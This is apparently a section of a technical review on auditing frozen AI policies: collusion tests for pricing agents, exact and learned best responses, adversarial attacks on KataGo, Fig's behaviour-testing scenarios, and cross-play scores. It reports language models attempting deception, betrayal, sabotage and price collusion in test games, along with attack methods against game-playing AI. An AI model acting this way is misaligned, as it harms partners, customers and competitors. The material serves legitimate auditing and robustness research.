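Even random policies return most of the time, so the return alone is poor evidence of a learned strategy. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, and usually leads to higher prices. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar result, with 92% of their sessions returning to the long-run prices from every state. They took this as a sign that the agents had learned to restart cooperation after any disruption.

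However, a single attractor is compatible with real punishment. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, studied a version of the game with only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. A win-stay, lose-shift policy charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise. Two firms with this policy return to the high price from any state within two periods. Yet a firm that undercuts then earns low profits for one period, and if the firms care enough about the future, neither can gain by switching to another policy. The auditor therefore has to check what the deviator earns before the high price returns, and whether it could have earned more by charging different prices in the meantime.

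### The same pattern from policies that can be exploited

Den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of policies that passes the forced-cut test even though one firm could gain by changing its behaviour. Both firms charge the low price in the period after firm A undercuts firm B, and the high price otherwise.

Suppose the auditor forces A to undercut once. A earns 0.368 in that period. In the next period both firms charge the low price and earn 0.223 each, and then both return to the high price and earn 0.338. The cut is unprofitable for A unless it discounts the future very heavily, and prices follow the same path as under win-stay, lose-shift. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B can charge the low price in every period and earn 0.368 instead of 0.338, a gain of 9%. The auditor would miss this unless they also forced B to undercut.

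In den Boer and colleagues' simulations of the two-price game, 41% of pairs learned win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% learned grim trigger. They count only these two policies as collusive equilibria. Both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, which means that many of the high prices came from pairs that had learned neither policy.

The deviator's own policy can also produce the pattern. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) trained pricing agents that could see only their own last price, so neither could respond to the other. When one agent was forced to cut its price, the other kept its price unchanged. The deviator then lowered its price even further before returning to the old level, and its profits fell during those periods.

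The standard test allows this because it returns control to the deviator's learned policy after the cut. In the original experiment, the deviator also often kept its price low in the following period, and Calvano and colleagues remarked that it was tempting to say it was taking part in its own punishment. To measure only the other firm's response, an auditor could script the deviator's later prices as well, for example by restoring its old price immediately after the cut.

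### Partners that do punish

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of the 2,048 trained agents with a scripted grim-trigger partner, which punishes undercutting by charging the competitive price. They started both firms at a cooperative price so that the partner would not begin by retaliating. Within four periods, 1,577 agents (77%) undercut the partner, and these agents never returned to cooperation. Agents that had learned how punishment works might be expected to avoid provoking it.

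The agents also did badly with other scripted partners. The price index averaged 0.155 across nine of them, ranging only from 0.12 with a partner that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 with one that always charged the monopoly price. It had averaged 0.67 with the agents' training partners.

The test shows that whatever the agents had learned about retaliation did not carry over to a new partner. This is not evidence that they recognised a threat and ignored it, because a frozen table contains only responses to last period's prices, so an agent cannot tell a grim-trigger partner from any other until the partner's prices differ. The starting prices may also have been off-path for many of the agents.

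The table was also large enough to hold a punishment rule. The researchers wrote two such rules by hand in the same 225 × 15 format. The first charged the competitive price whenever the other firm's last price was below a threshold. The second did the same, but also kept punishing if its own last price was low. When a scripted firm undercut for five periods and then stopped, the first rule punished it for exactly five periods and the second punished it permanently. The trained tables had no such structure. On average, an agent's price was only weakly related to the other firm's last price, with a mean rank correlation of 0.18 and individual values from −0.70 to 0.84.

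The agents' learned responses sustained high prices mainly within the original pair. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs, with learning still off, the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when the agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so differences in long-run price did not cause the drop. Each agent's responses led back to high prices only when combined with those of its original partner. Calvano and colleagues had earlier rematched agents with learning left on. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

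### A cut that fails and a plan that pays

The best-response calculation is the strongest evidence against the punishment reading. Because each policy is a fixed table, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could compute exactly the most profitable way to play against it, including what to do after each response. Playing this way instead of following the learned policy would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, with a median of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

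This is compatible with the finding that 92% of single cuts fail. The forced-cut test measures whether an agent gains by undercutting once and then returning to its old policy. An agent playing the best response can keep deviating and take advantage of whatever the other agent does next.

A made-up example with prices from the grid shows how large the difference can be. Both firms charge 1.78 at first. The deviator then cuts its price to 1.62, and the audited policy retaliates by charging 1.54. If the deviator follows its own policy and also lowers its price to 1.54, both prices climb back to 1.78. But if the deviator stays at 1.62, and the audited policy's table contains a price of 1.85 for the states that follow, the audited policy raises its price to 1.85 while the deviator is still charging 1.62.

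| Period | Prices after a single cut (deviator / audited policy) | Deviator's profit | Prices under the longer plan (deviator / audited policy) | Deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 / 1.78 | 0.323 | 1.78 / 1.78 | 0.323 |
| 1 | 1.62 / 1.78 | 0.355 | 1.62 / 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.54 / 1.54 | 0.250 | 1.62 / 1.54 | 0.239 |
| 3 | 1.66 / 1.66 | 0.292 | 1.62 / 1.85 | 0.383 |
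| 4 onwards | 1.78 / 1.78 | 0.323 | 1.62 / 1.85 | 0.383 |

The single cut lowers the deviator's discounted profit by about 1%. The longer plan costs the deviator more in period 2 but raises its discounted profit by about 16%. From period 3 onwards, the audited policy earns 0.209 a period instead of 0.323. This policy would pass the forced-cut test, because the test never reaches the states in which it responds badly.

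Courthoud had already found signs of the same weakness. When he retrained one agent from scratch against its frozen partner, it earned more than before. This happened both in Calvano and colleagues' setting and when agents saw only their own prices. The retrained agent gained nothing when its partner always charged the competitive price.

The agents do not find these plans during training because they stop trying them. As random pricing becomes rarer, play settles into a small set of states, and the estimates for all other states stop changing. According to Calvano and colleagues, random exploration alone updated each estimate about 20 times, enough to remove most of the influence of its starting value. But many of those updates were made while the other agent was also pricing more or less at random, so they are a poor guide to how it behaves after training.

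Whether the agents "punish" undercutting therefore depends on how punishment is defined. Their responses usually make a single price cut unprofitable, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that this may help to stabilise prices against simple deviations. But the responses do not protect most of the policies from a partner that searches for the best plan.

### The case for learned punishment

Calvano and colleagues had made their own comparison with best responses, and their results suggested the opposite. In about half of their sessions, both agents played a best response in the states that arose in normal play. The average shortfall in those states was 0.2%, and they concluded that there was "very little scope for exploiting the algorithms" after training.

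Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reconcile this with their 17.5% by interpreting the shortfall as the loss from one suboptimal move, after which the agent returns to its own policy. Under that interpretation, the results fit the one-shot deviation principle, because no single deviation is profitable in normal play, but some are profitable in off-path states, and a plan can combine them. The shortfall in the original study averaged 1.8% over all 225 states. A deviator that could gain 1.8% in every period would gain 36% in total, since the discount weights sum to 20.

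But in the online appendix, Calvano and colleagues define the shortfall as the gap between the agent's payoff and what it would earn by playing a best response. That definition already covers longer plans, so if they calculated the shortfall that way, the two studies disagree. The main paper, however, describes solving a system of linear equations. This fits the single-move reading better, because the equations for a full best response are not linear. Both teams have released their materials, so someone could settle the question by running the 2026 calculation on the original policies.

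Differences in training explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first stopped training after a fixed number of periods and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 periods. They then trained five more pairs under the original rules, without restarts and until the policies were stable. A single price cut was unprofitable in all five pairs, and the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4%. That gain is still large, and five pairs are too few to show how much further it might fall with longer training or more exploration.

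Calvano and colleagues also defended their interpretation in a 2023 paper, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso discuss. The 2023 paper distinguishes genuine collusion, which rests on punishment, from spurious collusion, in which prices stay high because the agents fail to notice that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues class the policies from their 2020 training method as genuine because of how the agents respond to forced cuts and because prices fall when agents care less about the future. The second reason does not depend on the forced-cut test, and the 2026 controls do not address it directly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso would call the same policies genuine with respect to a single cut and spurious with respect to the best plan.

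Newer algorithms may learn better responses. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained 100 pairs of neural-network agents that could charge any price within a range. Training took about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning, and the agents' average profit index was about 0.30. Frick then froze the policies and forced one agent to make the most profitable one-period cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%).

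The abstract presents this 36% as the share of simulations in which high prices are "mutual best responses", but it is the share of individual agents that passed the test. Responses are mutual only if both agents in a pair pass, and the share of pairs in which both do could be anything from zero to 36%. The pass rate is also a doubtful measure of learned punishment, because it was higher (41%) after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and agents had little to gain by undercutting.

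Frick's agents do have some features that the Q-learning pairs lacked. In the pair he examined most closely, prices could settle at either a high level or one near the competitive level. Small cuts led back to the high price and large ones to the low price, so the response depended on the size of the cut. Most of the profitable cuts gained very little, and 83% of the unprofitable ones remained unprofitable when the deviator repeated the same low price for five periods. Frick also tried one-period deviations to other prices. None of these tests lets the deviator adjust its plan to the other agent's responses. The exact best response does, and it was the test that exposed the Q-learning policies.

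### Language models that set prices

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) adapts the forced-cut test to language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next. Tran and Yu copy a running market, including its random seeds, and force one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10%. Later differences between the two markets then come from the cut, apart from small irregularities in how the models run.

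A firm that only maximises its current profit will still lower its price when its competitor does, by between 0.29 and 0.44 for each unit of the competitor's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a price drop as punishment only if it is larger than this and the competitor's cut is unprofitable.

Most of their training runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and what it learned depended on its training partner.

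- With copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed margin to its costs and did not respond to the other firm's price at all.
- With a tit-for-tat partner, it learned to keep its price high. Two copies of the resulting policy earned 1.50 times the competitive profit, but neither responded to a cut, so undercutting paid.
- With a partner that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts. Two copies earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, and each followed a 10% cut in full, which made the cut unprofitable.

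Only the forced cut distinguishes the last two policies. However, the matching policy's retaliation made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and only narrowly in two of those. In further tests, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the other copy matched them, while cuts of 20% were not.

If the model had responded to undercutting with a costly price war, its partner would have stopped undercutting for ten periods. The model hardly ever tried this, so it never learned to do it. When Tran and Yu inserted price wars into one in ten of its responses during training, the model learned to start them itself, but in three of four runs it did so only in situations similar to those where Tran and Yu had inserted them.

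Among models given only instructions and no training in the game, only GPT-5.2 punished undercutting. It matched a 10% price cut almost exactly, whereas a profit-maximiser would have followed about 37% of the cut. However, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some of the open models also mentioned them, in up to 16% of responses, but never carried them out.

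Tran and Yu also tested Q-learning agents and classified them as punishing because their response to a price cut was 1.3 times the size of the cut, and the cut was unprofitable. This agrees with the 92% that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found for single cuts. A language model could therefore receive the same classification and still lose heavily to a partner that kept deviating.

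## Searching for the partner that exploits the policy most

A forced price cut tests only one deviation, which the auditor chooses in advance. To find the most a partner could gain, the auditor has to search through the partner's possible strategies. The auditor freezes the audited policy so that it doesn't change during the search.

### The partner's decision problem

When several agents learn together, each one's best strategy shifts as the others change. A frozen policy does not change, so for the partner it is just another part of the environment, responding to each move by a fixed rule. The partner then faces a single-agent problem, known as a Markov decision process, with four parts:

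- The state covers the round number, the position in the game and the audited policy's memory.
- The action is the partner's next move.
- The transition gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends on the frozen policy and the rules of the game.
- The reward is the partner's payoff, or anything else the auditor wants the partner to maximise.

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind used this reduction to evaluate game-playing programs. In games with more than two players, the auditor can freeze all but one.

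The partner may not see the whole state. In poker, for example, it cannot see the other player's cards. Timbers and colleagues had their partner plan over the hands consistent with what it had observed. A partner that planned with the other player's actual cards would win more than any legal opponent could, so the audit would overstate the policy's weakness.

### Two formulas, two searches

Let π be the frozen policy, σ a partner's strategy and σ₀ the partner's baseline strategy. When π plays σ, the policy's expected total payoff is A(π, σ) and the partner's is P(π, σ). Then

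exploitability = max over σ of P(π, σ) − P(π, σ₀)

worst-case loss = A(π, σ₀) − min over σ of A(π, σ).

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the same strategy solves both problems and the two figures are equal. Timbers and colleagues study such games and compare the policy's worst result with the value of the game, which is what a player earns when both sides play perfectly. Mixed-motive games generally have no single value, so the auditor has to choose a baseline. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on finding equilibria, measures each player's gain relative to the strategies currently in play, which works for both kinds of game.

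When interests are mixed, the auditor needs a separate search for each formula. The searches differ only in the partner's reward, which is its own payoff in one and the negative of the policy's payoff in the other. The auditor can also look for a partner that harms the policy as much as possible without earning less than its own baseline. The table gives the solutions to all three searches for tit for two tats over 100 rounds, where steady cooperation earns each side 300.

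| Partner's aim | Best strategy | Partner | Tit for two tats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the most | Alternate, defecting first, and also defect in round 100 | 402 | 147 |
| Do the most harm without earning less than 300 | Alternate for 64 rounds, then defect for 36 | 300 | 130 |
| Do the most harm at any cost | Always defect | 108 | 98 |

Exploitability is 102 and worst-case loss is 202, but the policy loses only 153 against the partner that profits most. The middle row matters if a partner wants to hurt a competitor but cannot afford to lose money doing it.

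### Exact best responses

If the auditor can list all the states, dynamic programming gives the exact answer. The auditor works backwards from the last round, finding the partner's best move in each state. The value of a move is its immediate payoff plus the value of the state it leads to.

Against a partner that never defects twice in a row, tit for two tats has only two states. It is in the "clear" state if the partner cooperated last round or the game has just begun, and in the "warned" state if the partner defected last round. The policy cooperates in both. To check whether a second consecutive defection would benefit the partner, the auditor adds a "retaliating" state, in which the policy defects until the partner cooperates again.

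With one round left, defecting earns the partner 5 in the clear or warned state and 1 in the retaliating state. In the warned state with two rounds left, cooperating earns 3 now and 5 in the last round, for a total of 8. Defecting earns 5 now and 1 in the last round, for a total of 6, so the partner should cooperate.

| Rounds left | Clear | Warned | Retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, defect | 5, defect | 1, defect |
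| 2 | 10, defect | 8, cooperate | 5, cooperate |
| 3 | 13, either | 13, cooperate | 10, cooperate |
| 4 | 18, defect | 16, cooperate | 13, cooperate |
| 100 | 402, defect | 400, cooperate | 397, cooperate |

The calculation takes only 600 steps (three states, two moves and 100 rounds) and gives the exact gain and a plan for achieving it. For endless games with discounting, the auditor repeats the update until the values stop changing. The average gain of 17.5% against the pricing agents came from an exact calculation of this kind.

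The main limit is the number of states. Timbers and colleagues put the simplest common form of two-player Texas hold'em, with about 10¹⁴ decision points, at the edge of what is feasible, and Go has around 10¹⁷⁰. The method also fails if the list of states omits part of the policy's memory, because the auditor then gets an exact answer for a different policy.

### Training a partner

For larger games, the auditor can train a partner by reinforcement learning. This requires a simulator and a copy of the frozen policy to play against, but no list of states. The partner plays many episodes and learns to increase whatever reward the auditor has chosen. The auditor then freezes the partner too and measures its gain in new episodes, because reusing the training episodes would favour partners that were merely lucky in them.

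The trained partner's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better partner might gain more. For example, a partner that can only choose a fixed probability of defecting can earn about 3.3 a round against tit for two tats, a gain of around 30. The true exploitability is 102, and the gap is due entirely to the restriction on the partner.

Timbers and colleagues trained partners to exploit a frozen policy, combining a neural network with a search that looks ahead using the policy's own move probabilities. In two small games where exploitability can be computed exactly, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, the method recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of it. They also ran the method against three very simple policies in a simplified version of Texas hold'em, alongside an older method that relies on a poker-specific rule of thumb.

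| Audited policy | Exact exploitability | Found by the trained partner | Found by the poker-specific search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of the exploitability of one policy, while the other method found almost all of it. The poker-specific search assumes that the opponent will keep calling, which is exactly right for the second policy and badly wrong for the third. Since both results are lower bounds, an auditor can run several methods and report the highest result.

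A strong opponent is a poor substitute for a best response when measuring how much a policy can be exploited. Against a weak trained agent in Leduc poker, a near-perfect equilibrium strategy won only about 30% of what a best response would have won. The equilibrium strategy is designed to be hard to beat, so it does not adjust to the other player's mistakes.

A search can fail even when the policy is not robust, and the clearest example comes from chess. Timbers and colleagues trained a program in the style of AlphaZero, which learns by playing itself, and then trained a partner to beat versions of it saved at different points in training. The partner learned to beat an early version but none of the later ones. Yet the later network, when it played without lookahead, was too weak to beat the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest setting. Timbers and colleagues believe the partner never won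 a game to begin with and so had nothing to learn from.

Training also takes a lot of computation. An exact best response in Leduc poker took 30 microseconds to compute, while the learned one took 150 seconds, about five million times as long. The chess and Go experiments each used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day.

### Adversarial policies in Go

An adversarial policy is a partner trained to make one particular agent perform badly. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on simulated humanoid robots, which performed well below human level, so stronger agents might not have had the same weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

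The adversary trained by playing against a frozen KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

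The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above the best human level. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet both adversaries lost to human amateurs. Training the ring attack took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

These results show that a policy that beats strong opponents can still lose to weak ones. Ordinary use can also fail to reveal such weaknesses. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited either weakness.

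#### Defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's continued training on attack positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The team then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table also includes a figure from the team's own summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024), for the December 2023 network at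 65,536 positions.

| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
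| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions.

The defences helped. The separately trained attacker almost always lost once the defended program looked further ahead, and most attacks took more computing power than before. However, every defended program stopped the attack it had trained against but still lost to a variant that people find no harder to handle than the original. An auditor who retests a repaired policy only with the old adversary will therefore tend to conclude that the repair worked, even though the policy may still lose to a variant.

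Ju, Wu and colleagues reported in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) that a network mixing the standard design with transformer layers cut the attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 recorded games and did not train a new adversary against their network, so the result is comparable to the early success of KataGo's first defence. In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, quoted the Go champion Ke Jie as saying that people can beat the strongest programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. He said this on a livestream and it was not a controlled test, but it suggests that top players still consider the weakness unfixed.

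### Searching over scripts and starting states

When training a partner takes too much time or compute, the auditor can instead define a limited family of scripts or starting states, run the frozen policy on some of them, and keep the cases with the worst results. The developer can then replay these failures. Random search picks each case independently, while a genetic algorithm produces new cases by combining and slightly altering the worst ones found so far.

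The choice of script family can matter more than its size. The family that cooperates up to some round and then defects has 101 scripts, and the best of them gains 4 points against tit for two tats. The family that repeats a pattern of up to four moves has only 30, but one of them, alternation, gains 100 of the possible 102 points against the same policy. Fixed scripts work best against predictable policies. If the audited policy acts at random, a partner may have to see each move before choosing the next, which a fixed script does not allow.

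Wang and colleagues tried several hand-written attacks on KataGo. None worked well once KataGo had the rule against early passing, but the trained adversary beat that version 95.7% of the time at 4,096 positions per move. They would have missed the ring attack if they had relied on hand-written attacks.

#### Selecting starting states in cooperative games

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for starting states in which a trained team performs badly. The team members stay the same throughout, so the method does not test how any of them would respond to a new partner.

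Their filter, DisQ, compares the agents' estimates of the total reward they can obtain from the current state. Because all the agents share one reward, their estimates should roughly agree. If one estimate is 100 and another is 20, at least one is wrong, and the agents may fail to coordinate. DisQ adds up the differences between every pair of estimates and runs an episode only if the total is above a threshold, which Gross and colleagues set so that about one starting state in ten would pass. Checking a state requires one calculation per agent and no simulation.

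Gross and colleagues compared random and genetic search, with and without the DisQ filter, in four environments. They ran each test 25 times, with up to 1,000 episodes per run. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward fell in roughly the lowest 5% of rewards under random testing. In a game where one agent tells another where to go, genetic search with DisQ raised the failure rate from 5.0% to 18.2% when the agents shared a network. When each agent had its own network, it found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes (22.7%), while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000 (5.0%).

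The filter saved a lot of simulation but found fewer failures in total. It checks only the first state, so it misses disagreements that arise later. In a coin-collecting game with separate networks, it made no significant improvement. In one version of a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks, random search with the filter selected episodes with higher rewards than random testing did. The definition of failure is also relative, so even an excellent team would "fail" in about 5% of random tests.

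DisQ requires access to each agent's reward estimates, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not. It also does not apply directly to mixed-motive games. Two agents with different rewards should expect different totals, so a gap between their estimates does not indicate a problem.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another method, MADRID, which looks for situations that an agent handles badly. It does this without training an opponent or using the agent's internal calculations. Its quality-diversity search keeps a varied collection of these situations instead of only the worst one, which helps developers repair several weaknesses at once.

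### Generating scenarios with Fig

*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, October 2026) introduced a system that builds game scenarios for testing language models. A user describes a behaviour, such as betrayal, in ordinary words. Fig breaks the description into more specific behaviours, picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135 or invents new ones, and proposes changes to the rules, the other players or the tested model's instructions. A coding agent then writes both the scenario and the checks used to detect the behaviour.

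Gu and colleagues started with 436 combinations of behaviour and catalogue game. Fig accepted 240 designs, and 177 of them (73.8%) became valid scenarios, which is 41% of the original combinations. They report a yield of 25.7% for newly invented games. Building the scenarios cost about $210 per behaviour, not counting the test runs.

They then tested five models on 204 scenarios, including 27 from invented games, with three runs per model. For 60 scenarios, they could also run a matching game without Fig's changes. The last column gives the difference in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

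| Behaviour | Scenarios | Runs in which the model attempted it | Change from the matching game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 50 | 79.6% | +14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |
| Exploitation | 28 | 30.3% | +20.0 (1.1 to 44.4) |
| Deception | 31 | 54.8% | +5.9 (−4.5 to 17.6) |
| Covert coordination | 24 | 13.3% | −0.2 (−4.3 to 3.8) |
| Betrayal | 38 | 49.7% | +9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9) |
| Sabotage | 33 | 43.1% | +16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |
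| Average | | 45.2% | +10.9 (4.2 to 18.1) |

The average attempt rate of 45.2% is weak evidence of Fig's effect, because models also attempted these behaviours in unmodified games. The average increase of 10.9 points is better evidence. Among the individual behaviours, only exploitation and sabotage showed a clear increase.

Fig's exploitation scenarios test whether a model takes advantage of a loophole, not how much a partner can gain from the model, so they do not measure exploitability as defined above. Of the 177 catalogue scenarios, 168 combine several kinds of change. If a model betrays a partner after Fig has changed both the payoffs and the partner's behaviour, the auditor cannot tell which change mattered without testing each one separately.

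Fig's control over partners is its most useful feature for a behavioural audit. A program can check the history, defect after several rounds of cooperation, and leave the rest of the play and conversation to a language model. In one public goods game, Fig made the other players contribute more after the tested model had made two high contributions. The number of runs in which the tested model tried to mislead them by contributing rose from 2 of 12 to 8 of 12.

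### Is an optimised partner realistic?

A self-interested partner has reason to look for a best response to the policy, and a partner that learns from its own rewards may drift towards one with no hostile intent. A developer may still object that no real partner would plan so carefully against one policy. This objection is strongest for worst-case loss, because the Overcooked cook who blocks the delivery point forever gains nothing by it, and only a malicious or broken partner would do this.

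The Go results also weaken the objection. Finding the ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days, but a strong Go player on the team learned it just by studying the adversary's game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else, and he also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the attack on several more programs.

An auditor can reduce an exploit to a simple rule to check how much it depends on careful optimisation. Against tit for two tats, alternating between defection and cooperation earns almost as much as the best response, and any partner could find it by chance. If the gain disappears when the partner's plan becomes slightly simpler or less precise, the weakness is real but less likely to matter.

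When the audited policy is a language model, a partner that behaves oddly may also reveal that the game is a test. Human reviewers judged only 13 of 30 episodes realistic when scripts controlled every move of Fig's other players. After Gu and colleagues let a language model handle everything except the scripted triggers, the reviewers judged 29 of 30 realistic. However, the partner's other moves can then vary from run to run, so the auditor needs more runs to isolate the effect of the trigger.

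### Limits on knowledge and budget

The auditor can set limits on what the partner knows, how much computing it can use and how many practice games it gets, then search for the most exploitative partner within those limits, instead of assuming an all-knowing one.

An adversary's knowledge of the policy it attacks can greatly affect how often it wins. Wang and colleagues let their adversary query KataGo's network but not read its weights. When they used the same adversary, without retraining, against two other Go programs, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Tseng and colleagues' separately trained attacker won 81% of games when it used the defended network to look ahead, but 13% without lookahead.

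Sometimes a partner can learn enough within a single game. Suppose it knows only that the policy is either tit-for-tat or tit for two tats. It defects in round one and cooperates in round two. If the policy also cooperates in round two, it must be tit for two tats, and the partner can still earn the full 402. If the policy defects, the partner cooperates until the last round, then defects and earns 301, 1 point below its best possible score against tit-for-tat.

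The same probe is risky if the policy might be grim trigger. Against grim trigger, the partner would earn 103 points instead of the 302 available from cooperating until the last round. Against tit for two tats, the probe earns 100 points more than cooperating until the last round. If these are the only two possibilities, probing in round one is worthwhile only when the probability of grim trigger is below about one third. Uncertainty about the policy can therefore deter a partner even if the policy is easy to exploit, but this protection ends once the partner gets a copy of the policy to practise on.

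To show how the result depends on the search budget, the auditor can plot the best gain found against the number of practice games or the amount of computing used. Timbers and colleagues suggest treating the difficulty of learning an exploit as a separate measure. Exploitability alone does not distinguish a chess program that loses to one brilliant line of play from one that always resigns. Tseng and colleagues similarly ask how much computing an attacker needs, whether more lookahead protects the attacked program, and whether that program makes losing mistakes that a human would avoid.

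### Partners that learn during deployment

A partner in real use may lose points while it learns to exploit a policy. Suppose it loses 5 points an episode for 20 episodes, then gains 10 an episode. It breaks even after 30 episodes, so a policy that meets each partner only ten times is fairly safe from it. But if many customers use copies of the same frozen policy, the partner can learn on one copy and then exploit the others. An auditor can test for this by letting a partner learn over a realistic number of episodes and reporting its total gain, including the early losses.

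Tseng and colleagues suggest that the defended program could also keep learning while attackers look for weaknesses. Their results give this idea some support, because blocking a known attack took relatively little computing. In the nine-round defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. But the search was possible because the policy stayed fixed. If the policy kept learning, the state would have to include everything it might learn, and a partner could try to teach it bad habits.

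The simpler course is to update the policy at intervals and repeat the search after each update, starting both from the previous adversary and from scratch. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the newest attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues further trained an adversary that had been trained against an older version, and it beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games.

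## Pairing the policy with partners it did not train with

A policy can also fail with a partner that is not trying to exploit it. Two agents may each work well with the partners they trained with and still get in each other's way when an operator pairs them. To test for this, the auditor freezes the policy and pairs it with agents from other training runs, agents that use other algorithms, or people. The auditor then compares the policy's scores with these new partners to its scores with its training partner.

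### Scores across training runs

The easiest way to get partners the policy did not train with is to repeat the same training several times, changing only the random seed. The auditor then pairs player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues called the resulting table a joint policy correlation matrix in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). This invented example shows the total score per episode for four runs.

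| | Player 2 from W | Player 2 from X | Player 2 from Y | Player 2 from Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from W | 90 | 84 | 28 | 22 |
| Player 1 from X | 86 | 92 | 24 | 30 |
| Player 1 from Y | 28 | 34 | 88 | 20 |
| Player 1 from Z | 22 | 30 | 24 | 90 |

Agents that trained together are on the diagonal, where the mean score D is 90. The mean O of the other twelve scores is 36. The proportional loss is

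(D − O) / D = (90 − 36) / 90 = 60%.

This figure describes the training method, so an auditor assessing a single policy reads that policy's row instead. Player 1 from run Y averages 27 with partners from other runs, a loss of 69%, while player 1 from run W loses 50%. The average also obscures how well agents from W and X work together, which is almost as well as with their training partners. Because the twelve scores come from only eight policies, the auditor learns more by adding training runs than by adding episodes.

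Lanctot and colleagues applied the formula to pairs of agents with a limited view of the small maps they moved around. In laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other agent twice with a beam.

| Game | Trained together | Strangers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
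| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Reaching a destination | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

They report a 62.5% loss for the middle map, slightly more than their own means imply. They suggest that the last two games showed almost no loss because those games require no coordination. A low loss is therefore weak evidence of a robust policy unless the game makes partners depend on each other. When they trained each agent against a mixture of earlier policies, the loss on the largest map fell to 15%, and agents that trained together scored only slightly less than before (18.72).

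These scores sum both players' rewards. In a mixed-motive game, the auditor needs a separate table for each player, because one may gain from the new pairing while the other loses.

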